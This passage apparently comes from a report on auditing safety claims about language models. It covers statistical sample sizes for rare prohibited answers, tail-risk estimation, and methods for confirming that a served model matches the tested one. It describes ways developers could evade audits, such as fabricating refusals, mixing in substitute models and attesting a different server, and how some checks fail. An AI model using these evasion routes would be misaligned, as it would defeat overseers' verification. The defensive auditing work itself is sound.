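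In the records of that stage, the software had marked it "INVALID" because three processing steps ran twice after a local check timed out. Panossian published the mark with an explanation instead of removing it, and reported that neither stage supported the hypothesis. An auditor should expect errors in a safety test to be handled the same way.

Panossian also released the complete datasets from both stages, each with 320 samples. Because seeds often fail to reproduce a model's text, other people need the released outputs to check such results, and can use them even after the company has withdrawn the model.

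A matching digest shows only that the file has not changed since someone deposited the digest. If a developer invents 200 refusals and then hashes them, the digest will still match. Hashing also cannot reveal a run that nobody logged. For each request, Panossian retrieved the provider's own record of the input, which can be compared with the tester's log. That comparison is less useful when the developer is both tester and provider, because the same company holds both records. An auditor gets stronger evidence by sending the requests and storing the replies directly.

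Hashes can also protect a secret set of test items. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of its discrimination test hidden but publishes a commitment that lets outsiders audit that part without seeing it. The simplest commitment is the digest of the hidden file. An auditor of the running claim could publish the digest of a numbered pool of 10,000 requests, then use a public random number from a later date to pick the 200 for the test. This would prevent the developer from seeing the requests in advance and the auditor from choosing unusually difficult ones from the pool after the developer had registered its claim.

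### Cost, privacy and dangerous content

Complete logs are easy to store for a test like the 200-request one, which would produce a few megabytes of text. Long agent tests produce much more: a trial of 100 million tokens could fill about 400 megabytes, and someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 hours to read it. Auditors will therefore have to search most of it with software and read only samples themselves.

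NAAIMES leaves open what evaluators should prioritize when money is short. Testers cannot recover a reply they did not save, so it makes sense to store every input, output, setting and error first and economize on human review. Someone can read more of the log later if a dispute arises.

Privacy is a problem when test requests come from real users, or when an agent collects names and passwords while it works. Invented data avoids much of this problem. Morla and colleagues, for example, used synthetic profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients. Where real data is necessary, the auditor can remove personal details from the published copy, but this changes the file's digest.

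An auditor can hash each trial separately and combine the digests in pairs, repeating until only one remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the auditor reveal one trial from the log and prove that it belongs there. For 200 trials, the proof needs at most eight other digests, and the other 199 trials stay private. Each record should include a long random number before hashing. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry, such as a name, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

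Prohibited replies are the hardest part to share because their content is dangerous. The usual solution is tiered disclosure, which gives some readers more detail than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sets out three levels for biological safety tests. The public sees the models tested, example tasks, analysis methods, main findings and limitations. Trusted networks also get complete threat models and detailed methods. Specific model vulnerabilities and private datasets are shared only through private disclosure.

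ISED also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers themselves. It would let evaluators send methods of getting past safeguards to developers or to government institutes. That is better for reproducibility than sending them to the developer alone, because a second auditor cannot check a vulnerability without knowing how to trigger it. For an audit of the running claim, the tiers might look like this:

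| Reader | Material |
|---|---|
| Public | The claim and decision rule; settings; numbers of requests, trials, prohibited answers, errors and exclusions; a harmless example; digests of all withheld files |
| Second auditor or government institute | All requests and replies, the judge's logs, and the full system prompt |
| Developer | Its own system's prohibited replies, and the requests that produced them |

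A second auditor who receives the confidential files can use the public digests to check that they are the files behind the published result, and can say so publicly without revealing their contents. STREAM has a similar arrangement for details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in its report.

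Auditors have reason to withhold even harmless test requests, because developers could train later models on published ones. ISED concludes that evaluators can reduce this risk substantially only by holding back a large proportion of their test sets. The auditor of the running claim could give the developer the few requests that drew prohibited answers, so the developer can fix the problem, and keep the unused requests in the pool for the next test.

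## How many test items and repeated runs are enough

A complete record shows how many trials a tester ran, but not whether that number was large enough. The number needed depends mainly on how close the true failure rate is to the claimed limit, and on whether the trials use new requests or repeat old ones.

### New items or more repeats

Suppose a tester draws *n* items at random from a wider population and the model attempts each one *K* times. As before, *p*ᵢ is the probability of failure on item *i*. The average failure rate in the test can differ from the population's true rate because the tester may have drawn unusually hard or easy items, and because the model may, by chance, have failed those items more or less often than *p*ᵢ implies.

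A single trial on item *i*, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and averaging *K* independent trials divides it by *K*. The items also differ from each other, which adds Var(*p*ᵢ), and repeats do nothing to reduce this part. Averaging over *n* independently drawn items divides both parts by *n*:

> Variance of the test's average = Var(*p*ᵢ)/*n* + E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]/(*nK*)

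E means the average over the population of items. If the claim covers only the fixed items in the benchmark, the first term disappears, because the tester did not sample those items from a larger population. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the result.

Take a test with Var(*p*ᵢ) = 0.10 and E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] = 0.06, which would fit a model that fails on 20% of attempts overall. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

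| Design | Total trials | Standard error for the wider population | Standard error for the items tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 trial each | 200 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 200 items, 10 trials each | 2,000 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 items, 1 trial each | 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Running ten times as many trials on the same 200 items barely improves the estimate for the population, and even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 2.2 points. Running the 1,800 extra trials on new items instead cuts the standard error to 0.9 points. An auditor who sees "2,000 trials" in a report therefore needs to know how many items they covered.

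Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this split to recommend adding repeats until the second term is small next to the first, after which more repeats are almost worthless. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each item twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

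The best number of trials per item also depends on cost, since an expert may need an hour to write an item that the model attempts in seconds. If a new item costs *c* times as much as a trial, the cheapest design for a given precision has about √(*c* × E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]/Var(*p*ᵢ)) trials per item. With the figures above and *c* = 20, that is three or four trials.

A small pilot gives the numbers for this calculation. If the model attempts each item twice, the two results differ with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), so E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] is half the share of items with differing results. In the example, 12% of items would have differing results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this kind of agreement between attempts outcome consistency and treats it as worth reporting in its own right.

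Setting the temperature to zero removes the second term, but besides producing the misleading results described earlier, Miller points out, it can increase the variance between items. If a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature zero turns each chance into 0 or 1, which triples that variance from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated runs cannot reduce this variance.

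### What mixed models add

The formula above uses only averages. NIST's AI 800-3 also tries generalized linear mixed models, which other sciences have long used for repeated measurements on the same subjects. In its simplest form, such a model assumes

> log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) = *m* + *b*ᵢ

where *m* is the AI system's overall level and *b*ᵢ is the difficulty of item *i*, drawn from a bell curve. Fitting the model to all the trials at once gives estimates of the system's level, each item's difficulty and the spread of difficulties.

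Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 leading language models and three public benchmarks. The estimated scores were similar to ordinary averages, but the intervals for the wider population of items were often narrower. In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the usual formula gave the widest intervals, using several trials per item gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The usual formula also gave needlessly wide intervals for the fixed benchmark, because it included uncertainty from sampling items even though no items had been sampled.

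The models also show where the variation comes from. The systems averaged about 83% on two tasks, one using word problems about small tables and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the systems were more consistent on each question, and the questions differed more from one another. A tester with money for more trials should therefore favour new questions on the table task, while repeats would help more on the logic task.

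The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions, which NIST says testers can partly check against the data, but that is hard when failures are rare. If a test finds no prohibited answers, the data contain almost no information about how *b*ᵢ varies, and any narrow interval comes from the assumed bell curve. Simpler methods are safer for the running claim, where a good system will produce few failures or none.

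### When there are few failures or none

Suppose the true rate of prohibited answers is *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below a limit *L*, the tester needs enough trials that a system at the limit would be unlikely to get through without a failure. At the usual 5% level:

> (1 − *L*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − *L*)

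For a limit of 1.5%, this gives 199 trials without a prohibited answer. A limit of 1% needs 299 trials, and a limit of one in a million needs about 3 million. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the limit.

Once failures occur, the tester needs an exact interval, calculated from the binomial probabilities. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which a test would produce the observed number of failures or fewer only 5% of the time. The more familiar method adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate, but it is very inaccurate when counts are small. With no failures, the standard error is zero, so the upper bound is also zero, as if the tester had proved that the system never fails.

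The choice of interval method can change an audit's verdict, even when the model fails only once. Suppose an audit tests the claim that a model gives prohibited answers less than 1.5% of the time, and it finds one in 200 trials. The normal approximation gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.3%, which would support the claim, but the exact bound is 2.35%, which leaves it undecided. With the normal approximation, a system with a true rate of exactly 1.5% would pass about 20% of the time instead of at most 5%. The decision rule should therefore name the interval method as well as the confidence level.

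A test that rarely passes bad systems may still fail most good ones. Statistical power is the probability that a test supports a true claim. The next table shows the power of four tests of the running claim. Each test passes a system at exactly 1.5% at most 5% of the time.

| Prohibited answers allowed | Trials | Power if true rate is 0.5% | Power if true rate is 0.8% | Power if true rate is 1% |
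|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 37% | 20% | 14% |
| 1 | 315 | 53% | 28% | 18% |
| 4 | 608 | 81% | 46% | 27% |
| 36 | about 3,200 | over 99% | 98% | about 80% |

A developer whose system has a true rate of 1% needs about 3,200 trials for an 80% chance of a favourable verdict, but only about 600 if the true rate is 0.5%. Developers therefore have a reason to build in a safety margin, and regulators should be wary of reading much into a failed test of 199 trials.

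Comparisons between systems also need large samples. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-percentage-point difference between two models with 80% power takes about 970 questions, even when both models answer the same ones.

The limit should reflect how people will use the system. If the model answers 1% of attempts on average, the share of requests it answers at least once in ten attempts can range from 1% to 9.6%. The share is 1% if the model always answers the same 1% of requests and never answers the rest, as in System A, and 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) if every attempt carries the same independent risk, as in System B. To promise that fewer than 1.5% of requests will be answered within ten attempts, however the failures are spread, a developer must show a rate below about 0.15% per attempt. That takes 1,983 trials without a failure, ten times as many as the original claim required.

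### Why ten trials of one request do not count as ten

The zero-failure calculation assumes independent trials, each on a newly drawn request. Suppose a tester instead sends 20 requests ten times each and reports "no failures in 200 trials". A system that always answers 2% of requests and always refuses the rest has a failure rate above the limit, but it would pass this test 67% of the time, because it passes whenever the 20 requests include none that it answers. With 200 different requests, it would pass only 1.8% of the time.

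Repeated runs of one request share its difficulty, so the first result partly predicts the second. In the earlier example with 200 items and ten trials each, the 2,000 trials estimate the population's rate only about as precisely as 300 independent trials would. If nothing is known about how failures are spread across requests, it is safest to count only the distinct requests. The 20 requests above would then support a claim that the failure rate is below about 14%.

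Requests with different wording may not be independent either. For example, a tester who needs 3,200 requests might write 160 and have a language model rephrase each one 20 times. Statisticians call each group of related items a cluster. In the reading test DROP, 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this clustering with Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which means the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones.

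Testers should record which requests share a chemical, a template or an author, and calculate the error from the variation between these groups. They should also choose the groups at random, because 3,200 requests about five chemicals provide little evidence about the rest of the published list. When every count is zero, there is no variation to measure, so testers should be cautious and use the number of groups as the sample size.

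Repeated runs still help to give precise results for a fixed benchmark, and they are the only direct way to estimate how often a persistent user will succeed. They can also reveal failures that a single run misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to bypass the safeguards. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

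Some of those answers may have been flagged by mistake. Even if a judge model wrongly flagged only one harmless reply in 10,000, drawing 10,000 samples per request would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. A person should read the flagged replies before anyone reports such a figure.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Testers often look at results as they arrive, and stopping early may save money. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the number of trials was chosen in advance. Suppose a system gives prohibited answers exactly 1.5% of the time, and the tester checks the running total after 199, 315 and 418 trials. The tester stops and passes the system if there are no prohibited answers at the first check, at most one at the second, or at most two at the third. Any one of these checks alone would pass the system at most 5% of the time, but using all three passes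 it 9.3% of the time. If the tester kept adding trials and checks without limit, the chance of passing the system would approach 100%.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The tester can then stop at any moment and for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple version that divides the 5% allowance among all possible stopping points. After *n* trials, it adds a margin of

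> √(log(2/δₙ)/(2*n*)), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²*n*²)

This formula is valid but requires far more trials than necessary when failures are rare, because its margin has to be wide enough for a rate near 50%. Supporting the running claim would take about 58,000 trials with no prohibited answers, compared with 199 in a test of fixed size.

A running score designed for low rates works much better. It starts at 1. Each acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.995/0.985, or about 1.01, and each prohibited answer divides it by three. Each factor is the probability of that result if the true rate is 0.5%, divided by its probability if the rate is 1.5%. If the true rate is 1.5% or higher, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every trial and declare the claim supported once the score reaches 20.

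Passing takes 297 trials if the system gives no prohibited answers, and each prohibited answer adds about 109. A system whose true rate of prohibited answers is 0.5% would need about 660 trials on average. A system with a true rate of 1% would have only about a 60% chance of passing, however long the test ran, because the score compares the limit with a rate of 0.5%. The parties must choose that comparison rate beforehand, and a developer who expects a true rate near 1% should ask for a higher comparison rate.

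The test also needs a rule for ending without success. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, which stops when the interval for the violation rate lies entirely below or entirely above the limit. An audit would also need a maximum number of trials, after which the claim remains undecided. For large benchmarks, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines a confidence sequence with predictions based on earlier models' results, which help to choose the next question. Poor predictions make the test longer but do not invalidate the interval.

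Every stopping rule needs many trials on average when the true failure rate is close to the permitted limit. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves, for claims about a model's internal workings, that the average number of trials cannot fall below log(1/α)/*D*, where α is the permitted error and *D* is the information each trial gives for telling the true state from the nearest one that would make the claim false. The same formula applies to a failure rate. With a limit of 1.5% and a permitted error of 5%, the minimum average is about 660 trials for a true rate of 0.5%, 3,100 for 1%, and 87,000 for 1.4%. Near the limit, halving the gap between the true rate and the limit roughly quadruples this minimum.

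He and colleagues also measured what happens when researchers skip this work and judge a claim directly from an estimate. This led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their own stopping rule led to no such errors in 3,600 attempts. Before live tests on seven language models, they used a pilot to predict the cost of each verdict, and the actual cost fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims. An auditor could likewise use a pilot to tell the developer the probable cost of a verdict before the contract fixes the number of queries.

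### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish the failure rates people want from the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. One copy that just met this standard would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

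Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by considering what a reasonable observer should believe. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the software runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only 50%. Similarly, 200 trials without a failure give roughly even odds that the next 200 will also be free of failures. To be much more confident, the observer must have had good reason to trust the software before the test. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

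Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gets round this problem only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model gives prohibited answers to 1% of requests and a filter misses 1% of prohibited answers in general. The combined failure rate is one in 10,000 only if the filter also misses 1% of this model's prohibited answers. If the same unusual wording defeats both, the combined rate could be as high as 1%. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. An auditor should therefore test the combined system and treat a multiplied figure as a hypothesis.

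Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who took their earlier work to set a fixed limit on what testing can show. That limit depends on the system, the money available and the confidence required. They add that cheap computing has made very long tests possible, so the doubt is now whether the test software and scoring can be trusted.

This fits language models well. At 600 tokens per reply, three million trials would generate 1.8 billion tokens, the same as 18 hacking attempts at the 100-million-token budget that UK AISI used. A large developer could afford that. It would be harder to find three million independently drawn requests that resemble what real users will send. Scoring would also have to be extremely accurate. A judge that misses half of all prohibited answers doubles the bound, so a clean result would support only a bound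 of two in a million.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer trials

Several newer methods reportedly estimate rates too low for ordinary testing to measure. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the sample and then corrects for the change. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample replies from it, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

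Suppose the original model answers a certain request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, and the unsafe version does so once in five. In 500 samples, the original would probably produce no harmful answers, while the unsafe version would produce about 100. If each of those 100 answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated rate for the original is 100/(500 × 2,000), or the correct one in 10,000. In the experiments, such estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from direct sampling.

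The method requires the model's weights and exact probabilities, so an auditor can use it only with deep access or on an open model. It can also miss kinds of harmful reply that the unsafe version rarely produces. Each estimate is for a single request, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. Better estimates for 200 requests do not remove the uncertainty that comes from choosing those 200 rather than others.

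*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of test requests to predict how likely the most dangerous request in a much larger set is to produce a harmful output. The researchers estimate this probability for each test request and take the ten highest. On a suitable scale, the highest probabilities tend to rise in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of requests grows, so the researchers extend that line to the larger set.

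When 900 requests were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation but often too imprecise for a verdict. If the claimed limit on the worst request's probability of producing harmful output is 10% and the forecast is 3%, the true probability could easily be above or below the limit. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any useful instructions would have taken far more computation. The method assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, which is doubtful when attackers learn from each refusal.

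*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rare events without access to the model's internals. The method works in stages. It finds the prompts with the most extreme results, searches near them for more extreme ones, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. For instance, four stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give one in 10,000. The paper uses as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies.

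Their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs a graded measure, such as length, to track the search's progress. Refusals are hard to grade this way because a reply with no enabling steps may be close to a prohibited answer or far from one.

Nobody has checked these methods at failure rates as low as one in a million. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per request, and Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand. Butler and Finelli's objection therefore still applies. A model that fits moderate failure rates may be wrong about very low ones, and revealing the error would take more trials than anyone can practically run. An auditor can use a high estimate as a reason to investigate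 or to withhold support from a claim, but should not accept a low estimate in place of the missing trials.

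## Confirming that the model tested is the model in use

Even a large, well-recorded test is not evidence about the public service if the developer runs a different system there. Suppose an auditor finds that version 3 gives prohibited answers to 0.8% of requests, but the public service sends one request in ten to an older model that gives them to 20%. Users will then get prohibited answers about 2.7% of the time, which is above the 1.5% limit in the running claim. Using a compressed copy of the model or leaving out a filter could also make the public service behave differently from the system the auditor tested.

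### Substitution, drift and faulty serving

A company that deliberately substitutes a model usually does so to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do it. The company can serve a smaller model or a quantized copy, either for all requests or for only some of them. It can also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. Resellers have the same motive. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that answers to mathematics and science questions from one unofficial reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service.

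Drift is ordinary change caused by updates to the model, the system prompt or the servers. Faulty serving is a mistake that the company may not notice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a bug at Anthropic in 2025 stopped Claude from choosing its most probable tokens, and that the company took weeks to detect it. In the earlier example, where a reply opens with "Sorry" at 90% probability and "Sure" at 10%, such a bug would make every reply open with "Sure", turning refusals into compliance.

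Some incidents don't fit any of these descriptions neatly. The version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times in 2025, and xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. The technical checks can show that two systems differ, but auditors need the developer's logs and staff to find out why.

### Comparing samples from two sources

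An auditor can collect replies from a trusted copy of the model and from the public service, then test whether both sets could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If *A* and *B* are the two sources, the distance between them is

> average matches within *A* + average matches within *B* − 2 × average matches between *A* and *B*

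Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but a reply from *A* and one from *B* match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, whereas identical sources would give a distance near zero. To see whether chance could explain the 6, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

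With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

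Coding and chat prompts exposed more endpoints than Wikipedia passages did, so the choice of prompts matters. Prompts for a safety audit should include harmful requests. A comparison using only harmless questions would probably miss a disabled filter, because the filter would not have acted on them.

A provider can easily defeat this test by mixing in a few replies from another model. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the replies from a compressed model, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider. The test can also wrongly flag honest providers, because they use different temperatures, system prompts and serving software.

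*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both problems by scoring each reply separately under the claimed model:

> *z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ)/√(Σ*v*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ measures how surprising token *t* is (minus the logarithm of its probability), and *H*ₜ and *v*ₜ are the mean and variance of that surprise under the claimed model at that point. Replies from the claimed model should score near zero, while another model's replies will often score much higher. If an honest company uses an unusual temperature or system prompt, all the scores tend to shift together. The method therefore first finds the temperature that brings their total closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the endpoint if there are more of these than honest configurations normally produce.

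With 200 replies, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to the same conditions, never reached that rate in the main comparison. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% share of replies and detected a 25% share only 7% of the time. This is a serious gap for safety audits, because an older release may seem very similar in ordinary conversation but refuse less often.

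Auditors also need to match the reasoning effort of the two systems. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small temperature change only 8% of the time. But it also flagged a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort on the same model 61% of the time.

For a closed model, the auditor can send the same requests to the frozen copy provided for the audit and to the public product, then compare the outputs. This doesn't require the weights, but it can show only that the two systems behave alike on those requests. If the developer runs the same wrong model behind both, the comparison won't detect it.

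### Watching for changes after the audit

Repeating a full comparison every hour would be expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to detect that a model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities that the service returns for the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages from two periods. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

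The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Only one was among xAI's 14 endpoints, and none were among OpenAI's 19. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models with openly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

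Fewer than a quarter of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter reported probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text. It looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that even at temperature zero the reply sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the replies then all start with the same token.

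Over 23 days, this method detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI, a hosting company, explained one of them in its public changelog, which says it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method works poorly when a service hides the start of the model's reasoning, and it would be hard to use with Anthropic's newest models, which restrict the temperature setting.

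Neither alarm distinguishes a new model from new server software, or shows whether a change affects safety. Neither is likely to detect a change to a filter that acts only on harmful requests. An auditor should therefore respond to an alarm by questioning the developer and running some new trials of the safety test, and should also run some trials periodically even if there has been no alarm.

### Recomputing the outputs

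An auditor with access to the claimed weights can check the replies more directly. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, takes a finished reply and computes which token the claimed model would have chosen at each position with the same seed. Unlike a replay, it gives the model the provider's own text up to each position, so a small numerical difference early in the reply does not invalidate the rest of the comparison.

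The serving program vLLM chooses tokens differently than in the earlier four-word example. It gives each possible token a random number generated from the seed, multiplies that number by the temperature, adds the result to the model's raw score for the token, and picks the token with the highest total. If the auditor's totals are 4.90 for "Sorry" and 4.85 for "Here", but the provider's reply begins with "Here", rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.05. A gap of 1.8, from totals of 5.4 and 3.6, would be suspicious. The method caps very large gaps, then averages all the gaps over many tokens, counting each matching token as zero.

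Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs, so detecting a subtle fault takes many tokens. The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model when the honest runs used mixed hardware. Each figure is the probability that a faulty batch of tokens scores worse than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
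|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored intermediate results compressed to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

With matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature error. An auditor should therefore ask which chips and software the provider uses, as well as which model.

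The researchers also checked five public services for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, which requires no shared seed. Groq's results were close to the uncompressed model's, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit compression it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older chat format and system prompt, which probably explained much of their difference. A high score is therefore evidence of a different configuration, not necessarily a worse one. A dishonest company could also pass this check by serving the genuine model only at temperature zero.

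TOPLOC, a method by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), doesn't need a shared seed. As the model generates text, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in its final layer of calculations every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The auditor runs the finished text through the claimed model and compares the numbers. Small differences are allowed, but the fingerprint is rejected if, for example, more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size. Honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 such mismatches, while runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67.

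Ong and colleagues report that their method, TOPLOC, detected every change they made to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the precision test compared 32-bit with 16-bit calculations, and they acknowledge that 8-bit calculations are much harder to distinguish from 16-bit ones. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses small deviations such as quantization. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from just two tokens.

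A more serious weakness for a safety audit is that fingerprints don't prove the model generated the text. A developer could write 200 refusals by hand, run them through the genuine model and submit valid fingerprints. Token-DiFR can detect this because the seed determines which words the model should have generated. The two methods complement each other, so an auditor who can obtain both seeds and fingerprints should use both.

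The difficulty with closed models is access to the weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors usually see only the customer interface. The auditor would have to run the check on the developer's premises or leave it to a body that both sides trust with the weights.

### Hardware that attests what it ran

Secure hardware can provide evidence about a closed model without giving the auditor the weights. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how such a processor reports what it is running. The auditor sends a fresh random number. The processor combines it with a hash of the code and configuration it loaded, then signs the result with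 a key that the auditor can trace to the manufacturer. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old report.

The hash is useful only if the auditor knows what value to expect. Someone must inspect the serving code and calculate its hash, and the code must check the weights against their published digest as it loads them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the safety test itself inside secure hardware, which would hide the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer.

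A dishonest developer could still attest one server and send the public to another. It could also leave the filters outside the attested environment, where the report does not cover them. To prevent this, each customer's encrypted connection would have to end inside that environment, and someone would have to keep checking the reports. The arrangement also depends on trusting the chip maker, and *Attestable Audits* cites a practical attack on the memory of such hardware.

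Cryptographic proofs would avoid relying on the chip maker but are still too slow for routine use. Ong and colleagues estimate that one earlier method would take about 23 days to generate a proof for a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by having the provider seal a record of the whole computation before a random challenge selects a few parts to prove. In its test with a 70-billion-parameter model, selecting three parts gave a 1.86% chance of including any particular false part. If a provider falsified one part of every reply, checking 200 replies this way would have about a 98% chance of exposing it.

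The main checks differ in who needs the weights and in the size of the systems on which researchers have tried them.

| Check | Who must hold the weights | Reported cost | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples | Nobody outside the developer, if a trusted source of replies exists; the auditor, for *API-TAIL* | Under $1 per endpoint for Gao and colleagues; under $0.16 plus a few minutes of computing for *API-TAIL* | Commercial services for open models, and closed OpenAI models |
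| Monitoring for changes | Nobody outside the developer | From $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Commercial services, including xAI's Grok 4 |
| Recomputation | The auditor or a trusted body | One pass through each finished reply, which is faster than writing it | Open models of up to 30 billion parameters for Token-DiFR and 70 billion for TOPLOC |
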